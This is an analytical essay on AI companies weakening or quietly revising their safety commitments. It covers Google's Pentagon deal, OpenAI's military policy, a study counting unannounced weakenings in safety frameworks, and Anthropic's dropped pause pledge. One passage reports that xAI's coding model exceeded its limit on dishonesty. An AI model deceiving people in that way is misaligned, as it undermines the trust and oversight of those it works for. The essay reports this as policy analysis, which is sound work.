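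Google removed the pledges almost fifteen months before its classified AI deal with the Pentagon. The Information obtained the deal's terms, which Reuters summarises in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

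Google could hardly have signed those terms while the 2018 list was still on its website. A general-purpose model might have passed the "principal purpose" test, but Pichai had also written that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons", which it couldn't promise without a veto.

The 2025 principles are much easier to reconcile with the deal. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"), 王's (2026) Chinese account of the BBC's report, Google told the BBC in October 2026 that its reviews of public-sector contracts include compliance with its AI Principles. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind that month, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. Turner asks how Google can judge whether benefits outweigh harms if it can't know what the lawful purposes will be. Critics had warned in 2025 of roughly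 this kind of procedure, which Google can say it has followed whatever happens afterwards.

The drone contest partly supports both sides. Google's entry is hard to reconcile with the 2018 list, which suggests that the edit did widen what the company would consider. But according to records that Bloomberg reviewed, Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. Some restraint therefore remained a year after Google removed the written ban.

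### Would the old list have stopped the deal?

The order of events doesn't prove that the edit made the deal possible. By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing every major AI company to accept "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Under that pressure, Google might have signed even if the list had still been in place, and deleted it the same day.

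Google would then have had to break a public promise in front of its own staff. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to "reject any classified workloads" (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). The number later reached about a thousand, compared with roughly 4,000 for the Maven petition. Google did not back down this time. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "staying engaged with governments, including on national security" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

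The missing list was probably not the main reason the second protest failed. Nolan's article quotes Laura Nolan, a former employee who shares the reporter's surname and quit over Maven. She says that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder, and that layoffs have since weakened employees' position across the industry.

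Several people left instead. A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making power grids more efficient, resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the US and Israel (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

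### OpenAI's deleted ban

OpenAI made a similar change a year before Google. In January 2024, it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons.

Eleven months later, in December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to combine its GPT-4o and o1 models with Anduril's systems for defending against drones, according to Startup Daily. In this case, the change in wording clearly came before the contracts. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* reports that Anthropic and Meta also loosened their military restrictions in 2024, so by February 2025 Google's bans had made it an outlier. Its edit may therefore reflect what competitors were doing as much as a change of heart at Google.

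OpenAI faced a larger test in February 2026. It had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines, and on the day the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, it announced its own deal for classified work. It said the contract protected the same red lines, but some analysts found wide loopholes. Fortune (2026) reported that customers boycotted ChatGPT and a senior robotics engineer resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

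Even so, OpenAI seems to have got better terms than Google. It kept full control of its safety systems, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

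Google's published wording was more cautious than OpenAI's in early 2024, when Google still had its ban on weapons and OpenAI had just dropped its ban on military use. But two years later, legal experts told Nolan that Google's Pentagon contract appeared to be the most permissive yet.

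## Counting changes in companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI's mission is now a single sentence and Google's old list had four bans, so arguments about those edits were about a few words. A safety framework can contain dozens of separate promises; version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had 69. A reader can match each promise with its counterpart in the next version, see whether it became stronger or weaker, and check whether the company mentioned the change. The Midas Project had already been logging unannounced edits, but Zhu was the first to express them as a rate.

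### From commitments to a rate

Only seven of the twelve developers in the collection had published more than one labelled version, so the results cover only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may". Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which gave 710 instances to code.

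Zhu codes each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to another document or a list of recommendations. A commitment with no predecessor counts as added. A change that strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others counts as weakened. Rewording that leaves a commitment equally strong isn't a material change, but replacing "will" with "may" is. For example, Google DeepMind once promised that its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing. It now says they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

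The last step is to compare each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement post. If someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

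strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 involved 86 material changes.

| Code | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights as a security measure |
| Partly announced | 31 | Anthropic dropped a rule that a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of training scale, triggers a full assessment; it announced a new reporting schedule but not the loss of the trigger |
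| Silent | 27 | Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

The strict rate is therefore (31 + 27) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%. The coding is fairly generous to the company. For example, Anthropic (2026) never mentions deleting weights in its announcement, but Zhu counts that change as announced because Anthropic said in general terms that it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments."

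In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous version in a changelog. In the entry for version 3.0, it calls that version "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic published redlines for the revisions just before and after version 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. A list of changes would have helped readers more than a redline, which would have been hard to use for a complete rewrite.

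Across the eight revisions that came with a published account of the changes, 252 of 392 material changes were silent or partly announced, a strict rate of 64%. The lenient rate was 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

### How firm the numbers are

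The strict rate is much more stable than the lenient one. After a Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the rows, the strict rate was 67% and the lenient rate 53%. After three fresh runs of the model disagreed with many of the codes, Zhu re-examined 249 rows and recoded dozens of changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate barely moved, but the lenient rate fell to 30%. The lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a changelog line has to be to count as mentioning a change.

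Zhu was the only human who coded the changes independently. The other coders were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Two of them agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Agreement on whether a change was announced was lower, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and the overall rates shifted by only a few points.

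When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Both methods give every change the same weight, so the loss of a promise to pause development counts no more than the loss of one item from a list of tests. Zhu also did not compare AI companies with other industries, such as banks or drug companies, which may describe changes to their own policies just as poorly.

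### Mostly weaker, and less clearly announced

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from a single revision by Meta. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to about 48%, but that would understate the weakening, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost limit on what a company may release. The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments, and doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became 75% weaker or that three-quarters of companies drifted.

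Zhu found that xAI, in its June 2026 framework, replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement about acceptable risk and did not explain why. Its coding model had exceeded that limit the year before, so this weakening, like the change to OpenAI's line about financial return, came after the company had already stopped acting on the text.

Weakenings were also less visible. Under the strict rate, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Microsoft, for instance, changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its definition of dangerously fast AI progress and said the revision had "sharpened" such definitions. Meta was clearer, stating in its changelog that its response to a high-risk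 model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The gap nearly disappears under the lenient rate, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent. So companies were about equally likely to mention the general area of a weakening or a strengthening, but they were vaguer about the details of weakenings.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. In the first, Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, suggests that specialisation stops anyone from seeing the sum of many small deviations. On this view, the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. That would explain why the accounts are incomplete, but not why they are less complete about weakenings. In the second, from John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson, organisations maintain a formal structure for outsiders that differs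 from what they do. Companies would then describe what they add and say less about what they loosen.

Zhu thinks the second explanation fits better, but draws no conclusion about intent. I would give it less weight than Zhu does, partly because 62% of the additions were not fully announced either, which is odd if companies are displaying what they add. The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings. Anthropic's version 3.0 had four of them, and its rates for weakenings and strengthenings were almost the same. Someone proud of a new reporting scheme might also write at length about it and briefly about everything else without wanting to hide anything.

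### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic announced the most important weakening in version 3.0 and defended it at length. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case or the lead is gone. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them.

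Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that it had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments to act, but they hadn't. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The strictest safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that says security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

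In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Karnofsky (2026) says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own, so he sees little harm in admitting it. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will probably attract less if it reports that the risk is high and proceeds anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the new risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic added. Outside review of the risk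 reports is mandatory only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted important information.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company won't keep. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The old promise also had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency". In version 2.0, Anthropic extended it to cases where a rival had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

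Version 2.0 also weakened the pause commitment in a way that got much less attention. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to make them safe. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when the required safeguards weren't ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy" without adequate safeguards. Some promises to pause survived until 2026, including one about training. But news reports such as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* covered the February 2026 revision, sixteen months after the unlisted change, as the moment when Anthropic dropped its pledge.

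The February edit is strong evidence about what Anthropic intends, since the company says plainly that it will no longer promise to stop alone. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic was doing to keep its current models safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that documented commitments in general may not reflect actual practice, and in this case Anthropic loosened the text but kept its existing safeguards.

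### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI did almost the reverse, leaving its main text alone while its circumstances changed. As of September 2026, it had not updated OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet the new rules in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the newer one "watered-down" and lists what it leaves out:

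| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No matching commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No matching role |
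| Models that OpenAI uses only internally | Covered | Largely not covered |

The two frameworks differ less on outside testing than they appear to, because Zhu classifies the Preparedness Framework's clause as discretionary too. The missing promise to stop development matters more. It is OpenAI's most demanding promise, and OpenAI left it out of the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can penalize the company for failing to follow.

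Not For Private Gain takes this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the stricter practices. A more mundane explanation is that a company will promise as little as it can in any document it could be fined for violating, whatever it intends to do. These explanations could both be true. As with its Charter, OpenAI left the old text in place, so a redline would show no changes.

OpenAI's conduct under the older framework has been mixed. It had said it would update the framework before any model reached a critical level. But in August 2026 it preliminarily found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it had not yet written the standards for such a model. Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. However, OpenAI did pause some training and testing as Astra approached the threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls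 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before publishing the new version. The outdated framework may therefore have had some effect on the company's actions, though the pause also followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

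### Making companies list their changes

SB 53 requires a justification for material changes, and the EU code of practice requires a little more. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year, attach a changelog of how and why each update changed the text, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with general statements, for example by stating that its safeguard requirements are now less prescriptive. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no improvement.

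Enforcement is uncertain as well, since Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. Longer explanations don't seem to be a substitute for such a list. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and had a strict rate of 67%. Google DeepMind used 358 words for its April 2026 revision and had the lowest rate, 48%, while Microsoft used 291 and had the highest, 86%.

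Itemised lists may help. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, with a correlation of −0.58. But the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when items are counted per material change, so I wouldn't base the proposal on it. The better argument is that a complete list would, by definition, include every material change.

A redline would also leave nothing out, and Zhu says it would satisfy the proposed duty, but Zhu's own test suggests it would not. Anthropic's redline for its next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, marked all five of the material changes that Zhu found. For two of them, though, Anthropic published nothing that showed whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described the revision as two "minor updates" that did not significantly change the substance, plus some smaller edits for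 style and clarity. Zhu coded four of the five changes as weakenings.

That disagreement would keep coming up under a duty to list material changes, because the company would write the first list and SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". Someone else would have to check the list. Zhu points out that the EU's AI Office could calculate the rates itself from the updates it receives.

A duty to list changes could also encourage companies to write vaguer commitments, since a developer that promises little will have fewer changes to report. Many frameworks are already vague. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers against 65 criteria from established risk management, the median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.
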